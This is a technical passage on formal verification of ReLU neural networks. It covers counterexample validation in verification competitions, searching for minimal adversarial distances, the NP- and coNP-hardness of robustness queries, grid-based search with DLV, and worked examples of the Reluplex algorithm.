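The organisers of the annual verification competition usually do not know the correct answer to a query in advance. When tools disagree, they accept a reported violation only if the tool's counterexample is valid. Brix and colleagues explain that some tools submitted counterexamples with missing or inaccurate scores in 2024, so the organisers ignored all submitted scores and recomputed them from the inputs with ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX models.

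Even the recomputed scores can vary between machines, because computers round numbers and may carry out the same sum in a different order. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the 2025 competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting violations within 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, 433 unsatisfiable answers changed from correct to incorrect, 382 of them from a single tool, SobolBox.

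A tolerance can change the query. Suppose δ = 0.49998 in the example network. The highest possible yB is then 0.99996, so a tool that proves the query unsatisfiable is right. But if the validator accepts points where B falls short by up to 10⁻⁴, (0.49998, 0) passes as a counterexample. The two answers contradict each other, yet both can count as correct, the first for the original query and the second for the loosened one.

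For 2026, Ladner and colleagues checked the input and the output under separate rules:

1. The input must meet the original constraints exactly. For δ = 0.49998, the point (0.5, 0) fails this test because it lies 0.00002 outside the region.
2. The organisers recompute the output with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU. If it also meets the constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any tool that answered "unsatisfiable".
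3. If the output misses the constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns full points, but its counterexample cannot overrule an unsatisfiable answer.

Under these rules, a tool that returned (0.49998, 0) and a tool that proved the query unsatisfiable would both earn their points. The rules allow for small differences between a tool's arithmetic and the reference run, but a counterexample that is valid only within the tolerance does not count against a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so whether a point very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can still depend on how the program adds numbers.

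### Finding the nearest counterexample

A solver stops at the first assignment it finds that satisfies the query, wherever it lies in the region. At δ = 0.6 it may return (0.6, 0), although (0.51, 0) also has label B. To find the distance to the nearest adversarial point, a user has to run more queries with smaller values of δ.

Binary search works here because each box contains all the smaller ones. If a query is satisfiable at one δ, it is satisfiable at every larger δ, so a single threshold separates the two answers. In the example, the point (0.6, 0) puts the threshold between 0 and 0.6. The queries at 0.3 and then 0.45 are unsatisfiable, which raises the lower end to 0.45. The query at 0.525 is satisfiable. If the solver returns (0.51, 0.2), the upper end drops to that point's distance, 0.51, instead of 0.525. Each query at least halves the gap, so ten are enough to locate the threshold,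 0.5, to within 0.001.

Katz and colleagues tested five values of δ around each of five inputs to an ACAS Xu network. For the first input, Reluplex found adversarial points at δ = 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved there were none at 0.025 or 0.01. The nearest adversarial point is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05 away from the input. The query at 0.025, just below the threshold, was the slowest of the five and took 609 seconds, while the satisfiable query at 0.05 took 24 seconds.

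Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used the same search to measure how close a strong attack comes to the best possible result. They trained a small MNIST classifier to 97% accuracy, with 24 neurons in each hidden layer and fewer than 100 hidden neurons in all. They also trained a hardened version through adversarial training, repeatedly generating adversarial points and training the network on them.

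For each of ten test images, they looked for the nearest point that the network would assign to each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 searches per network and distance measure. Each search started from a point found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to reduce the distance to the original image together with a penalty that vanishes once the target digit has the highest score. Reluplex then narrowed the range until the gap was below 0.001. The averages below cover only the searches that finished:

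| Network and distance | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | Minimal average distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, largest change (L∞) | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard, total change (L1) | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Hardened, largest change (L∞) | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Hardened, total change (L1) | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

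Excluding the row with only six finished searches, the attack came fairly close to the minimum on average, but in many individual cases the minimum was 30% or 40% lower. Carlini and colleagues traced these gaps to local minima. The attack had settled at a point that no small step could improve, while a better one lay in another direction. The attack found the true minimum when they first moved the image slightly towards it, but random first steps made little difference.

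The finished searches are not a fair sample of all 90. On the standard network, the attack's average L∞ distance was 0.042 in the finished searches but 0.063 overall, so the searches that timed out tended to involve more distant adversarial points. The L1 searches were slower partly because they began with a much wider range to narrow. Carlini and colleagues also encoded each absolute value with a ReLU, which added 784 ReLUs to the query. The linear constraints for L1 in the previous section would have avoided this.

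Across the 35 L∞ searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. Reluplex had ruled out any closer adversarial point, to within 0.001, so the gain cannot come merely from the adversarially trained network resisting the attack. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial point was closer after training, by 12.8% on average.

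A forward pass confirms that a point is adversarial. Checking that no adversarial point is closer is harder, because that claim depends on the solver's unsatisfiable answers. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls the method the "ground truth attack" and describes it as too slow for large networks, though later work has made it more efficient.

### Typical points and similar images

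One counterexample does not show how common adversarial points are. In the example network, they fill about 9% of the box at δ = 0.6 and about 1% at δ = 0.51. The query is satisfiable in both cases, and the solver may return a point at the edge of the box or deep among the inputs labelled B. Some tools can provide more than one point. NNV's exact analysis can construct the complete set of counterexamples, according to its developers' description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues.

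A person may also see a counterexample as quite different from the reference image. The solver checks only the distance specified in the query, and the L∞ distance doesn't limit how many pixels change, as Serban, Poll and Visser note in *Adversarial Examples* (2018). With δ = 0.1, an MNIST image can differ from the reference in all 784 pixels, for a total change of up to 78.4. Yet the same query excludes an image in which a single pixel changes by 0.15, which a person might not notice.

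Carlini and colleagues call the choice of distance "a difficult question" and use L∞ and L1 mainly to stay consistent with earlier work. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) argue that verification research often neglects whether counterexamples are genuine, since a point can meet the specification without convincing a domain expert. The network's new label might be right if the change has turned the image into another digit or the network had mislabelled the reference image.

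Sometimes the counterexample is genuine but the property is too strict. Katz and colleagues checked whether ACAS Xu networks could give "clear of conflict" the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The behaviour later proved acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is distant.

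### Retraining on counterexamples

A counterexample that reveals a real fault can be used as training data. Katz and colleagues found such a counterexample in an ACAS Xu network that should have advised either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". At that input, the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

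The developer has to know the right answer for the counterexample to use it. In classification, the natural choice is the reference input's label, provided the changed input still belongs to that class. Pulina and Tacchella could compute the right answer for their robot arm with a simulator, so they could even use spurious counterexamples, which are points where only the relaxed network failed. These points suggested where the real network might be weak.

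Adding one such point to the 141 training examples and retraining reduced the limit that NeVer could prove from ±0.575 to ±0.4 metres. For comparison, Pulina and Tacchella trained ten networks, each with one random point added instead, and their best limits ranged from ±0.47 to ±0.6. Adding a second spurious counterexample reduced the limit to ±0.355, compared with ±0.4 to ±0.56 for ten new comparison networks. In both rounds, the chosen point gave a tighter limit than all ten comparison networks, but each round tested only one chosen point, and Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for the advantage.

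Most developers do not have a simulator that supplies the right answer. In an automated version, Pulina and Tacchella used the network's own output as the target instead. This helped less and gave a limit of ±0.45 metres. When they kept p fixed at 0.5, they needed 36 rounds to prove the same limit, which enlarged the training set by about a quarter. They warned that adding so many points could make the network fit its training data too closely.

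Correcting one point does not make the region robust. Suppose retraining changes the example network's score for B to h1 + 0.6·h2. The old counterexample (0.6, 0) now has a B score of 0.96, so its label is A. But at (0.6, 0.6), which is just as far from the reference input, h1 is 1.2 and h2 is 0, so the B score is 1.2 and the label is still B.

Retraining can also undo earlier results. Pulina and Tacchella found cases where adding a single training point left NeVer unable to confirm a limit it had previously proved. The retrained network has new weights, so the developer has to run every query again, including those that were unsatisfiable before.

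## Why an unsatisfiable answer must cover every linear piece

A solver can answer "satisfiable" as soon as it has found one adversarial point. To answer "unsatisfiable", it has to exclude infinitely many inputs. It can do this in finite time because a ReLU network divides the region into finitely many pieces and computes a simple function on each. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a state, active or inactive, for every ReLU neuron. With these states the network computes a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that produce these states form a polytope, a shape with flat sides.
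2. Every input in the region produces some choice of states, so the polytopes together cover the region.
3. The query is therefore satisfiable exactly when at least one polytope contains an adversarial point.
4. One such polytope is enough for "satisfiable". For "unsatisfiable", every polytope has to be free of adversarial points.

### From neuron states to linear pieces

Once each neuron's state is fixed as active or inactive, the class scores are affine functions of the inputs. An active neuron in the first hidden layer outputs its weighted sum and an inactive one outputs zero, and both are affine in the inputs. The next layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, which are also affine, and the same holds for every layer up to the class scores. Each choice of states is an activation pattern, and the affine function it produces is a linear piece of the network.

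The states also determine the polytope. A neuron is active where its sum is at least zero and inactive where its sum is at most zero, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the inputs. An input where the sum is exactly zero satisfies both, which causes no conflict because the neuron outputs zero in either state.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, turn the third step into an algorithm that lists the polytopes and solves one linear program for each polytope and each condition on the output. For a classifier with ten classes, that means up to nine linear programs per polytope. Each one finds the maximum, over the polytope, of another class's score minus the reference class's score. The network is robust if all these maxima are negative.

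For the example network with δ = 0.4, the states change along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0. These are the diagonals of the box, so the pieces are four triangles:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Part of the box | yB on this piece | Largest yB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | right | 2·x1 | 0.8 |
| active | inactive | top | x1 + x2 | 0.8 |
| inactive | active | bottom | x1 − x2 | 0.8 |
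| inactive | inactive | left | 0 | 0 |

The score of A is 1 everywhere and the score of B stays below 1, so the query is unsatisfiable. Each row has a short refutation. On the right triangle, an adversarial point would have to satisfy 2·x1 ≥ 1, but x1 ≤ 0.4 gives 2·x1 ≤ 0.8. On the top triangle, adding x1 ≤ 0.4 and x2 ≤ 0.4 gives x1 + x2 ≤ 0.8, which is also below 1, and the bottom triangle works the same way. On the left triangle, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 1, which is false.

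With δ = 0.6, the largest yB on the right triangle is 1.2. A solver that starts there finds an adversarial point with its first linear program and can skip the other three triangles.

A proof must cover every piece, however small. Suppose the example network had a third neuron, h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.7), and the score yB were h1 + h2 + 3·h3. With δ = 0.4, the new neuron is active only in the top right corner, on about 0.8% of the box. Everywhere else yB is still at most 0.8. But at (0.4, 0.4) it is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the label there is B, even though the adversarial points fill only about 0.06% of the box.

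### How many pieces there are

A network with n ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ activation patterns, but most of them usually can't occur for any input. Böing, Howar and colleagues give a simple case in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*. If a network has one input and two neurons with weights w and −w, one weighted sum is always the negative of the other, so the neurons are never both active.

For a single hidden layer and two inputs, geometry gives an exact limit. Each neuron switches state along a straight line. When one more line joins k − 1 others, it crosses each of them at most once, so they divide it into at most k segments, and each segment cuts one existing piece in two. The plane starts as one piece, so k lines create at most

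1 + (1 + 2 + … + k) = 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2

pieces. For 20 neurons this is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, while the number of patterns is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At most one pattern in about 5,000 is therefore reachable.

With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and the maximum number of pieces grows roughly like nᵈ when the number of neurons n is much larger than d. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, every on/off pattern can occur. A layer of 20 neurons that reads a 784-pixel image can therefore have all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces, at least if the pixels may take any value.

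Depth also raises the number of linear pieces, because a neuron in a later layer does not switch along a single straight line. Suppose the original example also has a neuron in a second hidden layer, h3 = max(0, h1 − h2 − 0.1). On the right triangle, h1 − h2 equals 2·x2, so the new neuron switches at x2 = 0.05. On the top triangle, h1 − h2 equals x1 + x2, so it switches at x1 + x2 = 0.1. On the other two triangles, h1 is zero and the new neuron is never active. The boundary is a bent line that cuts two of the four triangles, so six of the eight patterns are reachable.

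The enumeration algorithm of Froese and colleagues follows the same procedure. It starts with the whole input space, cuts it along the boundaries of the first layer, cuts each resulting piece along the boundaries that the second layer has on that piece, and continues to the last hidden layer. Each layer can therefore multiply the number of pieces by as much as a single layer could create. With two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, the upper limits are:

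| Hidden layers | Activation patterns | Upper limit on pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 211 |
| 2 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 44,521 |
| 3 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 9,393,931 |

A single layer of 40 neurons has at most 821 pieces, so splitting the same neurons into two layers allows about 54 times as many. For an ACAS Xu network, with 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the same calculation gives at most about 10³⁸ pieces. That is far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ activation patterns, but still too many for any computer to list.

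Böing and colleagues rewrote small networks as programs in which each ReLU is an if-statement, so each activation pattern is one path through the program. In their tests, inputs could trigger only about 1% of all patterns. For a network with 19 ReLUs, they first tried to check all 524,288 paths separately and had no result after five days. They then checked partial paths after each layer and dropped the impossible ones, which took five hours, or 50 minutes with the work spread over many processors.

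The 1% figure probably does not apply to larger networks. The team took 15 hours to list the reachable paths of a network with 38 ReLUs, then 5 minutes 25 seconds to check a property on all of them. If 1% of the paths had been reachable, there would have been 2.7 billion, and the team would have had to check more than eight million per second, so the reachable share must have been far smaller.

The list of paths depends only on the network, so it can be reused for other properties. Building it took 15 hours, while the solver MathSAT proved the same property in 43 minutes without a list. Listing the paths first was therefore slower for a single robustness query, and would save time overall only after about 24 properties.

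A query only has to cover the pieces that its region touches, and a smaller region usually touches fewer. In the example network, the box around the reference input (2, 1) touches one piece up to δ = 0.5, two up to 1.5, three up to 2, and all four beyond that. When the region touches only one piece, a single linear program settles a two-class query. Katz and colleagues describe an earlier method that relied on this by choosing a region so small that no neuron could change state. They point out that the method has no clear way to handle a reference input at which some neuron is exactly on the boundary between its states. The input (0, 0) in the example network is such a point, and every box around it, however small, touches all four pieces.

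### Why the query is NP-complete

Enumerating the linear pieces is slow when there are many of them. The main reason to doubt that any method, even one that avoids enumeration, is fast on every query is that robustness queries are NP-complete. This means that they belong to NP and that every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into a robustness query. An algorithm that solved all robustness queries in polynomial time would therefore prove P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

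Katz and colleagues' original proof that the queries belong to NP uses the adversarial input as evidence. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in it. Evidence has to be short, but the proof did not rule out that, for some networks, every adversarial input needs an enormous number of digits.

Using the activation pattern as evidence instead closes the gap. The pattern takes one bit per neuron, and a checker that has it only needs to solve a linear program. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of moderate length, so whenever an adversarial input exists, a short one does too. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses the same kind of evidence for the same reason.

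The harder half of the proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a query about a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". An example with three clauses is

(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (not q or r or s).

Katz and colleagues build the network from small parts called gadgets:

1. The network has one input per variable. The value 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
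2. For a negated variable such as "not p", it computes 1 − x, where x is the input for p.
3. For each clause, it adds up the three values, calls the sum t, and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − t). The result is 0 if all three values are 0. If at least one is 1, the result is exactly 1, because the ReLU removes any excess.
4. It adds the results for all clauses. The query requires this total to equal the number of clauses.

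In the example, setting q and s to true and the other variables to false gives t = 1, 3 and 1 for the three clauses. Each clause contributes 1, so the total is 3, as required. Making every variable false gives t = 0 for the first clause, so the total is only 2. As long as every input is 0 or 1, the query is satisfiable exactly when the formula is.

The inputs of a query can be fractions, however, and fractions break the translation. If every input is 0.5, then t = 1.5 for every clause, and every formula appears to be satisfiable. The construction needs another gadget that forces each input towards 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues proposed to compute, for a very small number ε,

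max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and to require a result between 0 and ε. They meant this to hold only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it does not work. For x = 2ε both terms are zero, so the input passes, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes, including 0.5.

Their replacement is

max(0, 0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5) − 0.5,

with the requirement that the result is exactly zero. The first two terms add up to the distance between x and 0.5, so the result is zero only if x is 0 or 1. At x = 0.5 it is −0.5, and at x = 0.2 it is −0.2. With this gadget the proof goes through. Sälzer and Lange note that Katz and colleagues also repaired this half of the proof in a later version.

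The construction does not yet look like a robustness query, but a simpler version by Sälzer and Lange comes very close. It has a single hidden layer and one output. For a formula with k variables, the output is

yB = (sum of the distances between each input and 0.5) − (sum of max(0, 1 − t) over all clauses).

The network also has a class A with the constant score k/2. Every coordinate of the reference input is 0.5 and δ = 0.5, so the region contains every input with coordinates between 0 and 1. At the reference input, yB is 0, so the label is A. The first sum reaches k/2 only if every coordinate is 0 or 1, and at such an input the second sum is zero only if every clause is true. B can therefore tie with A exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For the formula with p, q, r and s, the network has only 11 ReLU neurons, two for each variable and one for each clause.

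NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries of each size. It does not predict how long a solver will need for any particular classifier, and developers do not train networks to encode logic problems. Katz and colleagues expected their algorithm to perform poorly in the worst case, but found that its performance could be quite reasonable in practice.

### Why a proof of robustness may have no short certificate

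A satisfiable query always has a short certificate, either the adversarial input or its activation pattern. For an unsatisfiable query, the obvious certificate is a list of refutations, one for each linear piece, as with the four pieces of the example network. Each refutation is short, but the list can be exponentially long.

Complexity theory does not rule out a better kind of certificate, one that is always short and quick to check, but its existence would be surprising. The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a network is robust on a region is such a problem, because an adversarial point proves a "no". Wurm shows that the problem is coNP-complete for ReLU networks and L∞ regions, so it is as hard as any problem in that class. If every "yes" also had such a certificate, the problem would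 belong to NP as well, and so would every other problem in coNP. The two classes would then be equal, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

Many robust regions have short proofs, and the four refutations above form one such proof. The theory implies only that, unless NP = coNP, some robust regions have no short proof. Independently checking an unsatisfiable answer may therefore take a great deal of work, even when the solver has written down its complete proof.

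### Simpler networks and other kinds of robustness

Most of the obvious restrictions researchers have tried do not make the problem easy. The construction above shows that it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange also prove that it stays NP-hard when all weights and biases come from a set of three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Practical networks easily meet these conditions.

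Limiting the number of ReLU neurons makes these queries easier. A network with ten of them has at most 1,024 activation patterns, however many inputs it has, so a solver can try them all. If no neuron applies a ReLU, the network is a single affine function, and Wurm confirms that robustness under L1 and L∞ is then solvable in polynomial time.

With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, enumerating the linear pieces takes time roughly proportional to nᵈ. This is polynomial for a fixed d, but doubling the neurons multiplies the time by 32 when there are 5 inputs and by 1,024 when there are 10. Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the exponent if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, which is the widely held assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Enumeration is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case. Depth also adds difficulty,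 since deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited.

Other definitions of robustness are no easier to check. Wurm considers a requirement that the scores change by no more than a set amount within the region, and a "Lipschitz" requirement that they change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Checking either one is coNP-complete for L∞ regions. Checking the global version of the first requirement is also coNP-complete, as is deciding whether two networks compute the same function.

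Wurm shows that deciding whether the label is robust is at least as hard for L2 regions as for L∞ regions. But the proof that the L∞ problem is in coNP does not work for L2, because the checker's task is no longer a linear program.

### Covering the pieces without listing them

An exhaustive check need not take the linear pieces one at a time, as the four-step argument does. In the example network with δ = 0.4, suppose the solver fixes only the first neuron as inactive. Then yB = h2, which is at most 0.8, and this excludes the bottom and left triangles together. The solver must still check the right and top triangles, so it needs three checks instead of four.

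*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example in which the order of the case splits matters. The network's output is −max(0, 2·x1) + max(0, x1 − x2), with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and the query is whether the output can be −0.5 or lower. If the first neuron is inactive, then x1 ≤ 0, so x1 − x2 ≤ 0 as well. Both neurons then output zero, and this half of the search ends without another split. If the solver instead starts by fixing the second neuron as inactive, this implies only that x1 ≤ x2, which leaves the first neuron undecided.

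In larger networks one such step can exclude an enormous number of patterns, and modern solvers depend on this. The objection is therefore right about the method, but an unsatisfiable answer must still cover every piece, because a bound on a group of pieces is useful only if it holds on every piece in the group. Grouping also does not remove the worst case. Bunel and colleagues note that Reluplex may still have to split a query into every possible activation pattern, and the result of Froese and colleagues implies that no other complete method can always avoid such growth.

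Incomplete methods sometimes prove robustness without case splits, but their proofs still cover every linear piece. With δ = 0.2, interval arithmetic shows that both weighted sums in the example network lie between −0.4 and 0.4, so each neuron outputs at most 0.4 and yB is at most 0.8. This proves the region robust without examining each activation pattern separately. The bounds hold on all four pieces because the intervals contain every value that the neurons can take on any of them.

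This shortcut works in the example only while δ is below 0.25. At δ = 0.4 the same calculation gives yB ≤ 1.6, although the true maximum is 0.8 and the network remains robust up to 0.5. Tighter relaxations narrow the gap, but unless P = NP, any polynomial-time method that never makes a false claim must fail to prove some robust regions robust, because proving all of them would solve a coNP-complete problem.

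### Searching a finite grid instead

A finite set of test inputs can prove robustness if something guarantees how the network behaves between them. In the example network, the score for B is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, so it is convex, and a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. With δ = 0.4, the scores at the four corners are 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, so testing these four points proves the region robust. Most trained networks mix positive and negative weights and have no such guarantee.

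*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes DLV, a verifier based on a finite search. The user chooses a region and a set of "manipulations", steps that raise or lower chosen coordinates by fixed amounts. DLV applies these steps in every possible order until it leaves the region, and checks the label at each point it reaches. It then repeats the search in the hidden layers, changing the outputs of neurons instead of pixels, with finer steps in each layer. If the label changes there, DLV looks for an input that would produce the change.

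Huang and colleagues prove that this search finds an adversarial point if one exists, provided the steps are minimal. A step is minimal if no point between its ends has a label different from the labels at both ends. They add that computing minimal steps is impractical, so DLV approximates them by refining the steps from layer to layer. It uses a looser version of the refinement rule because the exact rule led to steps too small to search.

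"Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks" describes an experiment in which testing a few points missed a change of label. The network had two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and it classified points as above or below a curve with more than 99% accuracy. Each coordinate of the input (3.59, 1.11) could vary by up to 1. DLV, the paper's verification tool, first tested the centre of this region and the eight points one step away. All nine had the same label, although the label changed elsewhere in the region. DLV found a point with the other label only after it moved to the first hidden layer and searched with finer steps.

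Katz and colleagues object that an "unsatisfiable" from such a search is valid only if the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region. A network with one input and three ReLU neurons is enough to show why this matters. Let yA = 1 and

yB = 30 · (max(0, x − 0.1) − 2·max(0, x − 0.15) + max(0, x − 0.2)).

The score of B, yB, is zero everywhere except between x = 0.1 and x = 0.2, where it rises to 1.5 at x = 0.15 and falls back to zero. A search from zero in steps of 0.1 finds yB = 0 at every point it checks. A search over every linear piece always finds the spike, because the network's weights set the boundaries between pieces at 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

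Huang and colleagues defend the grid by arguing that digital images are discrete. Each pixel has one of 256 brightness levels, so a search that moves one level at a time would miss no possible image. They also doubt that continuous inputs help much and question whether Reluplex, which encodes the whole network, could ever handle practical networks. Their MNIST network alone had 630,016 ReLU neurons, compared with 300 in the largest networks that Reluplex had verified.

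The point about discreteness is correct in principle for images. A solver that treats pixels as real numbers may return a counterexample that no image file can store, and rounding it to the nearest brightness levels may restore the original label. But with δ = 0.1, each MNIST pixel has at least 26 possible levels, which gives more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images, too many to check one by one. Huang and colleagues also call a search in unit steps impractical. An unsatisfiable answer over the real numbers covers all of those images at once. The point about discreteness also does not apply to inputs such as the distances, angles and speeds in ACAS Xu, which have no natural smallest step.

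DLV does have an advantage in scale, but its result was narrower. It ran on a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. For one street sign it found no change of label, but it had varied only 20,000 of the 3.2 million neuron outputs in the second layer. In *A Unified View*, Bunel and colleagues excluded methods that test a limited set of changes from their comparison of verifiers, because such methods give no formal guarantee.

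## How Reluplex searches and postpones case splits

Reluplex starts with a rough guess at the value of every variable in a query and repairs the guess step by step. It splits on a neuron only after several repairs to that neuron have not lasted. Some queries therefore need no case splits, and most others need them for only a fraction of the neurons.

### Why general solvers enumerate cases

A general SMT solver that receives each ReLU as a disjunction has to choose neuron states before it can calculate much. In the example network, nothing connects h2 to s2 until the Boolean engine picks a state for the second neuron. Until then, the theory solver can give h2 any value, so it can always make yB = h1 + h2 reach 1. With δ = 0.4, it cannot refute the query until both neurons have states, and each refutation then excludes only one of the four combinations. The Boolean engine cannot rule out more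 combinations by itself, because it treats the two disjunctions as unrelated.

Katz and colleagues report that, in practice, solvers enumerate the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, which limits the approach to very small networks. They therefore moved the ReLUs into the theory solver, which can then work on a query while most neurons are not fixed as active or inactive.

### The simplex method

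Reluplex extends the simplex method. The version it extends stores a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable, along with a list of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called non-basic. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly, and the equations then determine the basic ones.

An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables. A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by solving the basic variable's equation for the non-basic one and substituting the result into the other equations. The swap changes no values, but it lets the solver update the variable that was basic.

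Suppose both neurons of the example network are active, so that yB = 2·x1, and the query requires yB ≥ 1. Both variables start at 0. The basic variable yB is below its lower bound and x1 can increase, so the solver pivots to x1 = 0.5·yB and sets yB to 1. This makes x1 = 0.5, which is within its bounds when δ = 0.6, so the solver has found a solution.

With δ = 0.4, x1 is now too high. The solver pivots back to yB = 2·x1 and sets x1 to its upper bound, 0.4, which makes yB = 0.8. This is too low again, but x1 can no longer increase. When a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable can move it in the right direction, the constraints are unsatisfiable. Here the equation and the bounds prove it, because 2·x1 cannot exceed 0.8 and yB must be larger than that.

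### The rules Reluplex adds

Reluplex treats the weighted sum s and the output h of each ReLU neuron as two ordinary simplex variables. The tableau connects s to the previous layer and h to the next, but contains no equation between them. The two may therefore disagree for a while, just as simplex lets a variable be out of bounds for a while. The full set of rules is:

| Rule | When it applies | What the solver does |
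|---|---|---|
| Update | A non-basic variable is out of bounds | Moves it within its bounds |
| Pivot | A basic variable is out of bounds and a non-basic one has room to correct it | Swaps their roles |
| Failure | A basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic one has room | Declares this case unsatisfiable |
| Repair the sum | h ≠ max(0, s), h ≥ 0 and s is non-basic | Sets s to h |
| Repair the output | h ≠ max(0, s) and h is non-basic | Sets h to max(0, s) |
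| Pivot for a repair | A variable in a ReLU pair is basic | Makes it non-basic, so that a repair can change it |
| Split | The bounds on s allow both signs | Creates one case with s ≥ 0 and one with s ≤ 0 |
| Success | Every variable is within its bounds and every pair agrees | Returns "satisfiable" with the current values |

Reluplex's rules do not specify the order in which to apply them. The solver that Katz and colleagues built first corrects all variables that are out of bounds and only then repairs a ReLU pair. A repair often pushes another variable out of bounds, so the solver returns to the simplex rules before it repairs the next pair. For each pair, it counts the repairs and the pivots made for them, and it splits on the neuron only when the count reaches five. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold because it worked well in tests.

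### A query solved without a split

Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules with a network that has one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output y:

s1 = x, s2 = −x, y = h1 + h2.

The Reluplex paper describes the example network's output y as always equal to its input x. Strictly, y is the absolute value of x, but the two are equal here because the query restricts x to values between 0 and 1. The query also requires y to lie between 0.5 and 1, so any x from 0.5 to 1 satisfies it.

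The solver rewrites the three equations with an extra variable for each:

a1 = −x + s1

a2 = x + s2

a3 = −h1 − h2 + y

The lower and upper bounds of a1, a2 and a3 are all 0, so the original equations hold exactly when these variables are within their bounds. At the start, a1, a2 and a3 are basic and every value is 0. The search then takes five steps:

| Step | y | h1 | h2 | s1 | s2 | x | a1 | a2 | a3 | Remaining problem |
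|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Set y to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 is not 0 |
| 2. Pivot a3 with h1, set a3 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | h1 is not max(0, s1) |
| 3. Set s1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a1 is not 0 |
| 4. Pivot a1 with x, set a1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a2 is not 0 |
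| 5. Pivot a2 with s2, set a2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Only step 3 is a ReLU repair. The others are ordinary simplex steps, which work backward through the network from the required output to an input that produces it. The final values match a forward pass on x = 0.5, with the first neuron active and the second inactive. The solver reached these states through arithmetic alone, whereas a solver working with disjunctions would have had to pick a state for each neuron first.

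### When repairs go in circles

Repairs alone cannot settle every query. Take the two-input example network again with δ = 0.4, where no adversarial point exists. Suppose the search has reached x1 = x2 = 0.4, with h1 = 0.8 and h2 = 0.2, so that yB is 1 as the query requires. The second pair disagrees, because s2 is 0. In the following steps, x1 stays at 0.4 and yB stays at 1:

| Repair | x2 | s1 | h1 | s2 | h2 | Pair that disagrees |
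|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | second |
| Set s2 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | first |
| Set h1 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | second |
| Set s2 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | first |
| Set h1 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | second |

Each repair of one pair breaks the other. The fifth repair of the second pair sets s2 to 1, which would require x2 = −0.6, outside the box. Simplex then moves x2 back to −0.4 and s2 back to 0.8, which breaks the pair again, and this cycle could repeat forever.

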